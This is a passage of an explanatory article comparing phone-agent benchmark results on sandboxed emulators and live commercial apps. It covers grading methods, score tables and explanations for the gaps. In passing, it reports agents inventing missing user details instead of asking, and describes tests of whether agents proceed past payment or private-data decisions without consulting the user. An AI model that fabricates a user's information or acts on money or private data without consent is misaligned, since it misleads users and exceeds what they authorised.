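# Why phone-agent benchmarks on live apps are harder than sandboxed ones, and how to measure the difference

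## How phone agents are tested in sandboxes and on live apps

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out a person's request by reading a phone's screen and tapping, swiping or typing on it. Papers also call it a mobile GUI (graphical user interface) agent or a device-control agent. Because it works through the screen, it can in principle use apps that other software can't access directly.

Researchers compare phone agents on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent completed each one. The main result is usually the success rate, the share of tasks completed in full. A sandboxed benchmark runs on emulated or self-hosted apps whose stored data the tester can reset before each task. A live benchmark (some papers say "in the wild") runs on commercial apps as the public uses them, with signed-in accounts and real networks. Most models score lower on live benchmarks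 than on the best-known sandboxed one, but they score as low or lower on some other sandboxed benchmarks.

### The agent's loop

Both kinds of test run the same loop. The agent receives the request and a view of the phone, returns an action, and gets a new view back. Alibaba's MAI-UI Team (2026), in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, write one turn of it as

(rₜ, aₜ) = π(I, oₜ, hₜ)

where I is the user's instruction, oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, and hₜ is the history of earlier observations, reasoning and actions. The model π turns these into a piece of reasoning rₜ and an action aₜ. Most agents send one action per turn. The MAI-UI Team's own agent can also send several at once when it does not need to see the screen in between.

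The agent's input varies. In *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2025), still the most widely used benchmark in the field, the agent can get a screenshot and the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that Android keeps for screen readers and similar aids. Each entry gives an element's text, its position and whether it responds to a tap. The agent sends back an action as a line of structured text, such as a click with its coordinates or a string to type. The few other actions include scrolling, going back, opening an app, waiting, answering a question and declaring the task finished or impossible.

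One of the AndroidWorld tasks is to send a given text message to a given number in Simple SMS Messenger. In a successful run, the agent might open the app, see a list of conversations and tap the button for a new message. It then types the number, confirms it, types the text into the message field and taps send. When it sees the message appear in the conversation, it declares the task finished. After each action the software waits for the screen to settle, because Android takes a moment to respond and an early screenshot would show the agent a half-drawn page. The agent also has a step limit, about twice the number of steps human annotators needed. The limit is 10 steps for pausing a stopwatch and 78 for merging three notes into one.

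The run ends when the agent declares the task finished, but the grade depends on whether the message was actually sent. The largest practical difference between a sandbox and a live test is how the tester checks this.

### A sandboxed test, step by step

AndroidWorld runs on an emulator, software that imitates a phone on a computer, and the phone is always a Pixel 6 with Android 13. Its apps either come with Android or are fixed versions from F-Droid, a repository of open-source apps. Rawles and colleagues picked only apps that need no login and can store their data on the device. AndroidWorld resets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 at the start of every task, so that "this week" means the same week for every agent.

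Each task that changes something on the phone is a small program. For the text message it works as follows:

1. It draws a random phone number and a random message and puts them into a template, which gives the agent's instruction.
2. It empties the phone's message database.
3. The agent runs.
4. The program opens the database and looks for a message with that number and that text. This is the state check.
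5. It empties the database again.

For most tasks, the program checks stored data rather than the screen, so the agent can reach the goal by any route. An agent that types a message but doesn't tap send fails. Other tasks include decoys, such as extra expenses beside the ones the agent has to delete, to catch an agent that deletes too much. A few outcomes, like a running stopwatch, are hard to read from stored data, so the program inspects the elements on the screen instead. When the task is to answer a question, the program compares the agent's answer with the expected one.

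The random filling gives AndroidWorld a practically unlimited number of variants, some harder than others. In the expense app, some categories are visible at once, while others, such as "Food", appear only after a sideways scroll. The agent that Rawles and colleagues tested could handle the visible categories but consistently failed when it had to scroll. Evaluations leave much of this variety unused. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), for example, ran one variant of each template with the random seed fixed at 30, the same seed as in the original paper. Fixing the seed gives every agent the same goals but tests only one variant of each template.

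AndroidWorld has 116 task templates across 20 apps, with the calendar, the system settings and a note-taking app supplying the most. The human baseline of 80.0% comes from two software engineers who had one try at each task. Most of their errors were misreadings or slips such as a wrong file extension. The baseline is a fair record of what two competent people do on a first attempt with unfamiliar apps, but it is far from an upper limit. The best agent at publication reached 30.6%.

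*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition of sandboxed execution, in which the environment has no outside dependencies and the tester can return it to any specified starting state. The paper classifies AndroidWorld as sandboxed under this definition.

### A live test, step by step

MobileWorld-Real, the MAI-UI Team's live benchmark, has 409 tasks over 104 apps used in China. Every task began as an everyday need that a human contributor wrote down. The team left out tasks that depend on a particular past order, shopping cart or bank card, because no one can reliably restore those.

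For each task, a scheduler picks a real phone from a pool of more than a hundred, checking that the device, app, account and network connection work. The agent then runs the usual loop, but with whatever content the apps serve that day. In one example, the user is meeting a friend and wants coffee. The agent looks up the address in the map app Amap, finds the most popular café within a kilometre on the review app Dianping, and summarises what people on the social app RedNote recommend there. The task takes 27 steps. If the agent encounters a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors, it can hand control to the user and continue afterwards.

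A tester grading a run on a live app can't check the app's database. If the text message from the earlier example had gone through a commercial chat app, it would be stored on the company's servers. The MAI-UI Team therefore uses a model judge, a vision-language model that reads the instruction and the record of the run, which pairs each action with its screenshot. Five such judges vote pass, failed, or environment error on each run. An environment error means that the run failed because of the device, account, network or service, not the agent's decisions.

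The team excludes runs with the third verdict, environment error, when calculating the success rate, so the rate is passes divided by passes plus failures. If 100 runs produce 80 passes, 10 failures and 10 environment errors, the success rate is 88.9%, compared with 80% if all runs were counted.

Two other live benchmarks run on physical phones. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes HyMobileWorld, which has 150 tasks graded blind by trained annotators. (Despite the similar names, MobileWorld is sandboxed, while MobileWorld-Real and HyMobileWorld are live benchmarks from different teams.) *MobileBench-OL* (2026) uses three phones carrying 80 apps, signed in to real, verified accounts. It uses physical phones because emulators often crash, run commercial apps unstably or fail to support login.

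Whether a test is live depends on who controls the app's data, so using a physical phone does not by itself make a test live. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) ran 16 of the AndroidWorld tasks on real Pixel 7 phones, but the test was still sandboxed because it used the ordinary set-up and state check.

### Arrangements in between

Several benchmarks are designed to offer the realism of commercial apps while remaining resettable. One way is to host an open-source equivalent. In MobileWorld, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the workplace chat app Slack with Mattermost, which lets them read the server's database. Another way is to build a simulated app, a resettable copy of a commercial one, as in *APPSim-Bench* (2026) and DigiWorld, D'Oro and colleagues' set of 15 apps.

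*SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) runs real third-party apps on emulators and restores each emulator from a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole device with its logins. Restoring the snapshot doesn't reset data on the app company's servers, so after each cycle of experiments a person has to undo the remaining changes by hand, for instance by unsubscribing from channels that agents subscribed to. The benchmark grades agents using screenshots and their actions. By the definitions used here, it is close to a live benchmark with a partial reset.

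Android in the Wild is an older dataset of recorded human demonstrations. Researchers compared an agent's actions with the recordings step by step, without running a phone, so the test is neither sandboxed nor live, despite the dataset's name.

### Where AndroidWorld stands now

Agents have nearly saturated AndroidWorld. Favreau and colleagues record that on 9 November 2026 its public leaderboard listed five systems at 100%, each self-reported from a single trial. End-to-end systems use one model to go straight from screen to action, and the best one listed scored 80.2%. *HyMobileAgent* reports 82.6% for another such model in July 2026. Most of the top systems instead use surrounding software that divides the work among several model calls and checks the results.

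That software affects the success rate a great deal. On 90 of the tasks, an early version of the system that Favreau and colleagues built succeeded 79.4% of the time, against 41.7% for a single agent using the same model without the extra components. An AndroidWorld score therefore measures the whole system, and it is a mistake to quote it as a measure of the model alone.

The perfect scores deserve some caution. *Coati* (2026) reports three trials of one system at 89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8%, and declines to rank that system against self-reported single trials. A re-run in *AndroidFlux* (2026) measured 71.6% for an agent with a reported 97.4%. Even so, saturation is real. The final system from Favreau and colleagues averaged 98.0% on task variants held out of development and graded by the official checker, and solved 94.0% of the tasks in all three runs.

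At that level the benchmark can no longer distinguish a good agent from a better one, because the top systems fail only a few tasks and each task is worth 0.86 of a percentage point. Kong and colleagues made this argument in December 2025, when the leaders had passed 90%. They also objected that AndroidWorld doesn't cover shopping or workplace messaging, and that its instructions spell everything out, which real users seldom do. Some groups responded by building harder sandboxes. Others moved to live apps, and new benchmarks for real phones kept appearing through 2026. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 150 requests over 40 apps, all third-party except the phone's own photo gallery.

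### Four meanings of "harder"

When an agent does worse on one of these newer benchmarks, people tend to call the benchmark "harder," which can mean at least four different things.

The tasks may be harder because they take more steps, use more apps or leave out details the agent has to ask for. The café errand would be long on any phone, and testers can write long and vague tasks for a sandbox too.

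The environment of a live app may make the same task harder. The MAI-UI Team lists pop-ups, expired logins, permission requests and CAPTCHAs as obstacles that sandboxes rarely produce, and live interfaces and content also change from week to week. But moving to commercial apps could make some tasks easier. Rawles and colleagues found that open-source apps are often harder because they have less polished interfaces and fewer shortcuts than popular apps.

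Grading can be stricter or noisier. Some AndroidWorld tasks combine two checks and give half credit for passing one, while HyMobileWorld counts a task only if the agent completed all of it correctly. A database query returns the same answer each time, but a judge reading screenshots may pass a run in which a message was never sent, or fail one that reached the goal by an unusual route. Such errors can raise or lower a score.

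Finally, an agent may be less familiar with a live test than with a sandboxed one. AndroidWorld's tasks are public, and developers train on its environment. For example, the pool of devices for training HyMobileAgent included about 500 running AndroidWorld. When a benchmark always starts from the same state, an agent can succeed by repeating taps that worked before. D'Oro and colleagues recorded successful runs by a leading model and wrote a script that replayed the taps without looking at the screen. On MobileWorld, the script succeeded 41.5% of the time and the model 32.7%. On DigiWorld, where the content, visual theme and starting screen all vary, the script succeeded 6.9% of the time and the model 45.7%. They did not try the script on AndroidWorld, where filling in the tasks at random should offer some protection, though less when everyone uses seed 30. Familiarity can also raise scores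 on a live benchmark. The MAI-UI Team kept the MobileWorld-Real tasks out of training, but trained their agent on the same pool of real phones that they use for the test.

Moving a model from AndroidWorld to HyMobileWorld changes all four things at once. Two thirds of HyMobileWorld's tasks involve either several apps or mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside a larger one. The phones and networks are real, human annotators replace the state check, and the Chinese apps are not the ones developers know from AndroidWorld. If the success rate then drops by thirty points, any of the four changes could account for most of the drop. Identifying which one does requires a comparison that keeps the other three fixed.

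## The same models' scores on sandboxed and live benchmarks

Few researchers have run such a comparison. Phone-agent developers far more often publish many models' success rates on one sandboxed and one live benchmark. These scores can't isolate what causes the gap between the two benchmarks, but they show how wide it is and which models it affects. In some cases, the live score is higher than the sandboxed one.

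### AndroidWorld and HyMobileWorld

Tencent's HyMobileWorld (July 2026), the live benchmark that annotators grade blind, divides its 150 tasks equally: 50 use a single ordinary app, 50 use a mini-program and 50 use several apps. All of them reflect everyday phone use in China, and the models run under identical conditions. *HyMobileAgent* sets the results beside AndroidWorld scores for seven models. Four are general vision-language models from Google, ByteDance, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three are specialists, trained mainly to operate screens. (In a model's name, 8B means eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model.)

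| Model | Kind | AndroidWorld (%) | HyMobileWorld (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | general | 80.2 | 52.0 | −28.2 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | general | 71.5 | 44.7 | −26.8 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | general | 70.7 | 40.7 | −30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | general | 56.0 | 27.3 | −28.7 |
| HyMobileAgent | specialist | 82.6 | 42.0 | −40.6 |
| MAI-UI 8B | specialist | 70.7 | 12.3 | −58.4 |
| UI-Venus 1.5 (30B) | specialist | 77.6 | 9.7 | −67.9 |

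The general models lose between 27 and 30 points each. Tencent's own agent loses 41, and the two specialist models from other developers lose 58 and 68. UI-Venus 1.5 beat Seed 2.0 Pro by six points on AndroidWorld, but Seed 2.0 Pro completed more than four times as many tasks on HyMobileWorld. If HyMobileWorld were harder for every model by a similar amount, the ranking should have stayed roughly the same. Because the gap depends so heavily on the model, no single number can express how much harder HyMobileWorld is.

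### AndroidWorld and RealMobile

Xiaomi's RealMobile (June 2026) has 100 tasks across 14 popular apps, run on physical phones signed in to test accounts. Fifty-seven tasks need more than one app, and ten need at least four. Only ten test basic operations. Most of the others require the agent to carry information between steps, or to plan and compare. Sixteen test whether the agent refuses or stops when it should, for example when the user asks for a cycling route from Beijing to Times Square in New York.

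Xiaomi's SeerRay Team (2026), in the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, give scores on both benchmarks for eleven models. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Kind | AndroidWorld (%) | RealMobile (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1.8 | general | 70.7 | 65.0 | −5.7 |
| Xiaomi-GUI-0 (30B) | specialist | 78.9 | 72.0 | −6.9 |
| MAI-UI-8B | specialist | 70.7 | 33.0 | −37.7 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Thinking | specialist | 69.8 | 31.0 | −38.8 |
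| UI-TARS-1.5 | specialist | 64.2 | 24.0 | −40.2 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct | specialist | 69.8 | 22.0 | −47.8 |
| Step-GUI-8B | specialist | 67.7 | 15.0 | −52.7 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B | specialist | 77.6 | 21.0 | −56.6 |

All the specialist models except Xiaomi's own agent again lose many points, while the one general model loses less than six. UI-Venus-1.5-30B often got partway through a task, reaching 44.6% of the sub-goals but finishing only 21% of the tasks.

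Xiaomi's report gives RealMobile scores but no AndroidWorld scores for five other general models. Tencent's report gives AndroidWorld scores for three of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.2% on AndroidWorld and 85.0% on RealMobile, Seed 2.0 Pro 71.5% and 80.0%, and Claude Opus 4.7 56.0% and 60.0%, so all three did somewhat better on Xiaomi's live phones than in the sandbox. The two teams' set-ups differ, so leads of four to nine points mean little. Still, none of the three had a drop like the 27 to 29 points they lost on HyMobileWorld.

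### Higher scores on live apps

AndroidWorld is an easy sandbox by 2026 standards. MobileWorld is harder, with longer tasks that more often cross between apps. The MAI-UI Team ran ten models on the 117 MobileWorld tasks that need only the screen, with a limit of 50 steps, and on the 409 live tasks of MobileWorld-Real (July 2026). The live tasks cover seven areas of phone use, including shopping, social media, and financial services such as payments. The team labels nearly half of them hard, and some leave out details that the agent has to ask for. The scores below come from the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*. The last column gives scores on a second live benchmark, AndroidDaily.

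| Model | MobileWorld, screen-only tasks (%) | MobileWorld-Real (%) | Difference (points) | AndroidDaily (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent 27B | 82.1 | 92.2 | +10.1 | 97.5 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2 | 88.7 | +15.5 | 95.2 |
| Qwen-UI-Agent 35B | 65.0 | 87.4 | +22.4 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1 | 86.2 | +28.1 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1 | 85.4 | +15.3 | 92.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5 | 84.7 | +17.2 | 93.0 |
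| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 62.3 | 72.7 | +10.4 | 79.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.6 | 62.6 | +7.0 | 67.6 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B | 17.1 | 33.0 | +15.9 | 61.7 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct | 43.9 | 32.4 | −11.5 | 60.9 |

Nine of the ten models score higher on the live benchmark. The exception is GUI-Owl-1.5-32B. Being a specialist doesn't by itself explain this, because UI-Venus-1.5-30B is also a specialist and nearly doubles its score.

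These results appear to conflict with the introduction to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, which warns that models that do well in simulation often fail on real devices. UI-Venus-1.5-30B shows how both can be true. It completed 77.6% of tasks on AndroidWorld and 17.1% on MobileWorld, which are both sandboxed, and 33.0% on MobileWorld-Real, which uses live apps. Whether live apps seem harder or easier than sandboxed ones therefore depends on which sandboxed benchmark is used for the comparison.

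Part of the live advantage may come from the scoring. Leaving out environment errors raises every live score, and the model judge may mark some failed runs as successes. Environment errors seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, though. If the team had counted them as failures, they would have had to spoil 33% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 18% of GPT-5.6 Sol's to bring each model's live score down to its MobileWorld score. Both models used the same pool of phones, so there is no obvious reason why one would have an error rate almost twice as high as the other's. The choice of tasks may matter more. Excluding tasks that depend on past orders or shopping carts probably removed some of the awkward work people do on their phones.

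### Two versions of AndroidDaily

*AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported a best score of only 62.0%, for Gemini 3 Flash. The scores in the AndroidDaily column, reported two months later, are high enough to suggest that leading models have almost solved this live benchmark. It has 350 tasks over 94 commercial apps on physical phones. About half the tasks ask the agent to find and compare information, and the rest involve either creating or sending content or practical jobs such as booking. Nearly two thirds have three or more constraints that the agent must satisfy together. Each run ends after 60 steps or 40 minutes, and a person stands by to deal with problems such as the phone's screen switching off.

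Two months of progress can't explain a rise from 62.0% to 97.5%, because older models also scored higher in Alibaba's test. The "thinking" version of GUI-Owl-1.5-32B scored 21.6% in Sui and colleagues' test, while the "instruct" version scored 60.9% in Alibaba's. A likelier explanation is that Alibaba used an earlier, easier version of the benchmark. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes a previous AndroidDaily, which also ran on real apps, and two specialist models have published scores on both versions. UI-TARS-1.5 scored 56.6% on the earlier version and 42.3% on the later one, and Step-GUI-8B scored 52.5% and 29.1%. This explanation is still an inference, however, and the MAI-UI Team cite the paper on the later version as their source for the benchmark.

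On the 350-task version of AndroidDaily, the drop from AndroidWorld looks much like the one on HyMobileWorld. Seed 2.0 Pro scores 45.4%, against 71.5% on AndroidWorld. UI-Venus-1.5-8B scores 22.9% against 73.7%, and MAI-UI-8B scores 9.7% against 70.7%. The Step-GUI models from StepFun, which made AndroidDaily, score below 30%.

### Scores since July 2026

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, published by the phone maker vivo in September 2026, has the newest paired scores. Its live benchmark, MobileGUI-VBench, is the set of 150 requests over 40 apps mentioned earlier. Several of the models below are newer than any in the July reports.

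| Model | Kind | AndroidWorld (%) | MobileGUI-VBench (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.1 Pro | general | 72.4 | 82.3 | +9.9 |
| BlueLM-GUI (35B) | specialist | 84.9 | 87.4 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | general | 80.1 | 78.3 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | general | 63.8 | 56.9 | −6.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | general | 78.4 | 66.4 | −12.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | general | 85.3 | 64.2 | −21.1 |
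| UI-Venus-2-9B | specialist | 80.2 | 49.6 | −30.6 |
| PhoneBuddy (4B) | specialist | 83.2 | 39.0 | −44.2 |

Close to 40% of the requests test whether the agent consults the user at the right moment. An agent fails if it proceeds past a decision about money or private data without handing control to the user, even if it finishes the task. An agent that operates the phone well can therefore score low because it doesn't consult the user when it should. This may be why Claude Opus 4.8 scores 56.9% on this benchmark and 84.7% on MobileWorld-Real.

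Two models can score similarly on AndroidWorld but very differently on other benchmarks. UI-Venus-1.5 30B scored 77.6% on AndroidWorld and UI-Venus-2 9B scored 80.2%, but their respective scores were 24.1% and 49.6% on MobileGUI-VBench, and 17.1% and 65.8% on MobileWorld. The 65.8% comes from the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), which also gives MobileWorld scores of 76.1% for UI-Venus-2 27B and 74.4% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, but no scores on these live benchmarks.

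### What a raw gap mixes together

The next table collects four models that appear in several reports. The first two score columns are sandboxes and the rest are live benchmarks.

| Model | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld | HyMobileWorld | AndroidDaily (350 tasks) | RealMobile | MobileWorld-Real | MobileGUI-VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2 | 58.1 | 52.0 | – | 85.0 | 86.2 | – |
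| Seed 2.0 Pro | 71.5 | 63.2 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 80.0 | – | 80.8 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7 | 27.5 | 12.3 | 9.7 | 33.0 | – | – |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B | 77.6 | 17.1 | 9.7 | – | 21.0 | 33.0 | 24.1 |

Seed 2.0 Pro's scores on live benchmarks range from 44.7% to 80.8%. That 36-point spread is wider than the model's 27-point drop from AndroidWorld to HyMobileWorld. Because HyMobileWorld and MobileGUI-VBench both run on live apps, the difference between their scores comes from the choice of tasks and apps, the grading or the way each team ran the model. The same factors must also contribute to any gap between sandboxed and live scores.

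The effect of step and time limits is relatively easy to measure. When developers raised MobileWorld's limit from 50 steps to 100, UI-Venus-2-9B's score rose from 65.8% to 75.2% and the 27B Qwen-UI-Agent's from 82.1% to 85.5%. Time limits especially penalise slow models. Gemini 3 Pro took 30 seconds a step on AndroidDaily and scored 58.6%, below the faster Gemini 3 Flash. Sui and colleagues attribute its score to long tasks that overran the 40-minute limit.

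Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed per task. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* gives Step-GUI-8B's AndroidWorld score as 67.7% with one attempt and 80.2% with three. vivo's report lists the 80.2%, while the Xiaomi team uses the 67.7%. Comparing a single-attempt live score with the three-attempt AndroidWorld score would add 12.5 points to the apparent gap.

Agent developers wrote all five live benchmarks, and in two cases the developer's own agent came first. But Xiaomi-GUI-0 trails Gemini 3.1 Pro and Seed 2.0 Pro on RealMobile, and HyMobileAgent trails the same two model families on HyMobileWorld. Overlap between what a company trains for and what it tests seems a bigger worry than deliberate favouritism. Xiaomi built RealMobile from real user traffic, and it also collected training data from real user requests on the hundred busiest commercial apps. Vivo reviewed its own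 models' failures and gave extra weight in MobileGUI-VBench to the kinds of situation where they failed. Even if every test task stays out of the training data, an agent from the same company has trained on similar tasks.

Equal differences in percentage points also don't represent equal differences in difficulty, because a model with a 12% success rate can fall by at most 12 points. A later section therefore converts success rates to logits.

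### Does sandbox training transfer poorly?

The developers mostly blame training. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* takes MAI-UI-8B's 33% on RealMobile as a sign that agents trained on emulators, recordings and public benchmarks cope badly with real phones. *HyMobileAgent* likewise points to a difference between the situations that rival models were trained on and those that arise in live Chinese apps. This explanation is plausible, because an agent that has seen only clean, successful runs has had no practice recovering when something goes wrong. In the logs, Sui and colleagues found that general models often backtracked or made a new plan after a pop-up or a wrong screen, while specialist models tended to carry on regardless or repeat the same actions. It also fits that Xiaomi-GUI-0, which was trained largely on physical phones, loses 7 points, while UI-Venus-1.5-30B, a model of the same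 size, loses 57.

The specialists also score much lower on other sandboxes. UI-Venus-1.5-30B drops 60 points between AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, almost as many as between AndroidWorld and HyMobileWorld. MAI-UI-8B drops 43 points between AndroidWorld and MobileWorld. Neither drop to MobileWorld involves a live account or a commercial network, so these models' AndroidWorld scores seem to overstate what they can do elsewhere, whether sandboxed or live. Narrow training would explain this better than the mere fact of training in a sandbox.

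Training on real apps doesn't always close the gap either. PhoneBuddy was trained on recordings of real and simulated apps, and the versions in *PhoneBuddy* (2026) that also received reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) practised on real phones. It scores 83.2% on AndroidWorld but 53.5% on MobileWorld-Real and 39.0% on MobileGUI-VBench. The real-app data may well have helped, though, since PhoneBuddy is a 4B model and still beats two specialist models of 30B or more by 20 points on MobileWorld-Real.

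Practice in simulation can carry over to live apps. *Trace2World* (2026) trained a 9B model by reinforcement learning in simulated apps rebuilt from recordings of real ones. The model's score rose by 5.4 points on AndroidWorld (57.8% to 63.2%) and by 11.1 on AndroidDaily (47.2% to 58.3%). The model may have learned from the simulated apps what commercial apps look like, which it couldn't learn from AndroidWorld's open-source apps.

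In the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, Vivo continued training the same partly trained model in two ways. Reinforcement learning in a live environment raised its score on the company's easier benchmark from 74.9% to 82.0%, while learning from stored runs lowered it to 73.9%. Both methods used runs from real phones, and no version trained in a sandbox, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on real phones works better than training in a sandbox.

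Unfamiliar apps are another possible explanation, and some evidence supports it. Tencent tested whether models could find a named button or field in still screenshots, where pop-ups and expiring logins could not interfere. On ScreenSpot V2, a standard public test of this skill, UI-Venus 1.5 (30B) found 96.2% of the targets and MAI-UI 8B found 95.2%. On Tencent's screenshots of Chinese phone apps, both found about 82%, while Gemini 3.1 fell only from 96.3% to 95.0%. If the Chinese set simply had harder targets, Gemini's score should have fallen further.

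Small differences of this kind add up over a task. If a task takes ten taps and the agent can't recover from a miss, an agent that hits 95% of its targets would finish 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of such tasks, and one that hits 82% would finish about 14%. This calculation is crude. GPT-5.4-Pro found 84.1% of the targets, which implies a success rate of 18%, but it completed 40.7% of HyMobileWorld, so it evidently recovers from many of its misses.

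Some tasks also depend on local knowledge that screenshots don't show. One RealMobile task is to give a video on Bilibili "triple support", which means liking it, saving it as a favourite and giving it a virtual coin. An agent that doesn't know this custom will probably fail on any phone, even if the app is stable.

Longer and more complicated tasks account for part of the gap, and for general models it may be a large part. Seed 1.8 scores 46.3% on AndroidDaily overall and 58.9% on tasks with at most two constraints, which closes about half the distance to its AndroidWorld score of 70.7%. UI-Venus-1.5-8B rises from 22.9% to 31.5% on the same simpler tasks, which closes only about a sixth of the distance to 73.7%. Results on RealMobile's ten basic tasks are consistent with this pattern, though the sample is small. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Seed 2.0 Pro and Xiaomi-GUI-0 completed all ten, and UI-Venus-1.5-30B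 completed four.

Complexity therefore explains little of the gap between the specialists' sandboxed and live scores. The main candidates are narrow training and unfamiliar Chinese apps. The MobileWorld scores support narrow training and the screenshot tests support unfamiliar apps, but these explanations overlap, because an agent trained on a narrow range of apps will be unfamiliar with most others. HyMobileWorld, RealMobile and MobileWorld-Real all use apps from the Chinese market, so separating the two explanations would require a live test of the same specialists on commercial apps in English.

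## What the tasks demand apart from the environment

Some phone tasks would be harder than others even if every app behaved perfectly. A task may take more steps, use more apps or leave out details. It may also require the agent to carry facts from one app to another, find a rarely used function or recognise that it can't do what the user wants. MobileWorld is the best case for studying these demands because, like AndroidWorld, it is sandboxed.

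### From AndroidWorld to MobileWorld

MobileWorld has 201 tasks in 20 apps. Of these, 62.2% need more than one app and 12.4% need at least three, whereas 9.5% of AndroidWorld's tasks need more than one. When Kong and colleagues ran the same GPT-5 agent on both benchmarks, it took 27.8 steps per task on MobileWorld and 14.3 on AndroidWorld.

In 116 of the tasks (117 in later papers), the agent works only through the screen. In another 45, the request lacks a detail that the agent needs. Annotators wrote a complete request, such as one to email a particular address, then replaced the address with "Kevin" and checked that the address appeared nowhere on the phone. The agent has to ask a simulated user, a language model that has the address. The remaining 40 tasks combine the screen with outside tools. For example, the agent fetches a file from GitHub with a tool, then sends a summary through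 the chat app.

Five models that scored between 63% and 67% on AndroidWorld lost 43 to 62 points on MobileWorld. Part of that loss comes from missing abilities rather than from the length or complexity of the tasks. GUI-Owl-7B, for example, cannot ask the user questions or call tools, so it could not complete over 40% of the tasks. Its score fell from 66.3% to 4.5% overall, and it scored 7.7% on the screen-only tasks, which require neither ability. On those tasks alone, the five models still lost 38 to 59 points.

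*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang et al., 2026) reports a "cross-benchmark difficulty drop" for every agent with leaderboard scores on both benchmarks. It also tests coding agents that never see the screen and instead send Android typed commands, for instance to delete a file or query an app's database. The table shows three of the leaderboard agents and four of the coding agents, all on MobileWorld's screen-only set.

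| Agent | Works through | AndroidWorld (%) | MobileWorld (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-235B | screen | 76.7 | 39.7 | −37.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct | screen | 69.8 | 43.9 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | screen | 63.7 | 12.8 | −50.9 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | commands | 71.8 | 51.9 | −19.9 |
| mini-swe-agent with Sonnet 4.6 | commands | 70.7 | 43.6 | −27.1 |
| Terminus-2 with GPT-5.3 Codex | commands | 63.2 | 36.2 | −27.0 |
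| Terminus-2 with MiniMax M2.7 | commands | 55.2 | 16.8 | −38.4 |

Agents that work by command can't misread an icon or miss a button, yet these four lose 20 to 38 points. This is good evidence that MobileWorld's tasks are harder in themselves, though not conclusive, because some of its apps keep their data on a server, which makes the data harder to reach by command as well.

Practice in AndroidWorld's apps doesn't explain the drop either, at least for one model. *OpenMobile* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 2,800 synthetic tasks in AndroidWorld's environment. Its AndroidWorld score rose to 64.7%, from the 47.6% that Gu and colleagues list for the model without this training. Its score on MobileWorld's screen-only tasks rose from 9.4% to 17.4%. The AndroidWorld gain is larger in points, but the odds of success roughly doubled on both benchmarks, so the practice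 seems to have carried over. Before this training, the model already scored 38 points lower on MobileWorld than on AndroidWorld.

### Which demands cause trouble

Kong and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effect of extra steps from the effect of extra apps. A set of 45 tasks that Gu and colleagues wrote separates them better. Ten of the tasks are bulk jobs, such as deleting every installation file in the Downloads folder, and nine combine several apps. To say who sent a text during yesterday's meetings, for example, the agent has to read the meeting times in the calendar and remember them while it checks the messages. Three screen-based agents completed 33% to 57% of the bulk jobs but at most 11% of the cross-app tasks. Three command-based agents completed 73% to 77% of the bulk jobs and 26% to 48% of the cross-app tasks. Both kinds of agent therefore did much worse on the cross-app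 tasks. The set is a poor way to compare the two kinds with each other, because Gu and colleagues chose task types that suit commands.

How much a vague request affects an agent's success rate depends on whether the agent asks for the missing detail. On MobileWorld, GPT-5 completed 62.2% of the tasks with a missing detail and 54.0% of the screen-only tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro completed 24.4% and 55.6%. GPT-5 asked an average of 1.11 questions per task, and Gemini 3 Pro asked 0.36. Agents that don't ask tend to invent the detail. For instance, when a user wanted a driving distance that depended on their hometown, an agent assumed a town.

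The best evidence on rarely used functions and impossible goals comes from another sandboxed benchmark. *VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has 149 tasks for 27 open-source apps and runs on AndroidWorld's platform. The best of nine agents used Gemini 3 Pro to plan and UI-Venus-72B to locate things on the screen. It completed 36.9% of all tasks, and 54.6% of the tasks about what an app can do or where to find a function, such as the page in a fitness app for recording a new weight.

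The same agent completed 4.6% of the tasks in which the request conflicts with what is on the phone. In one, the user asks the agent to delete "all 3 notes" in a folder that contains four. The agent should notice the mismatch and ask about it, which takes very few steps. An agent using GPT-5.1 completed none of these tasks.

### Counting steps

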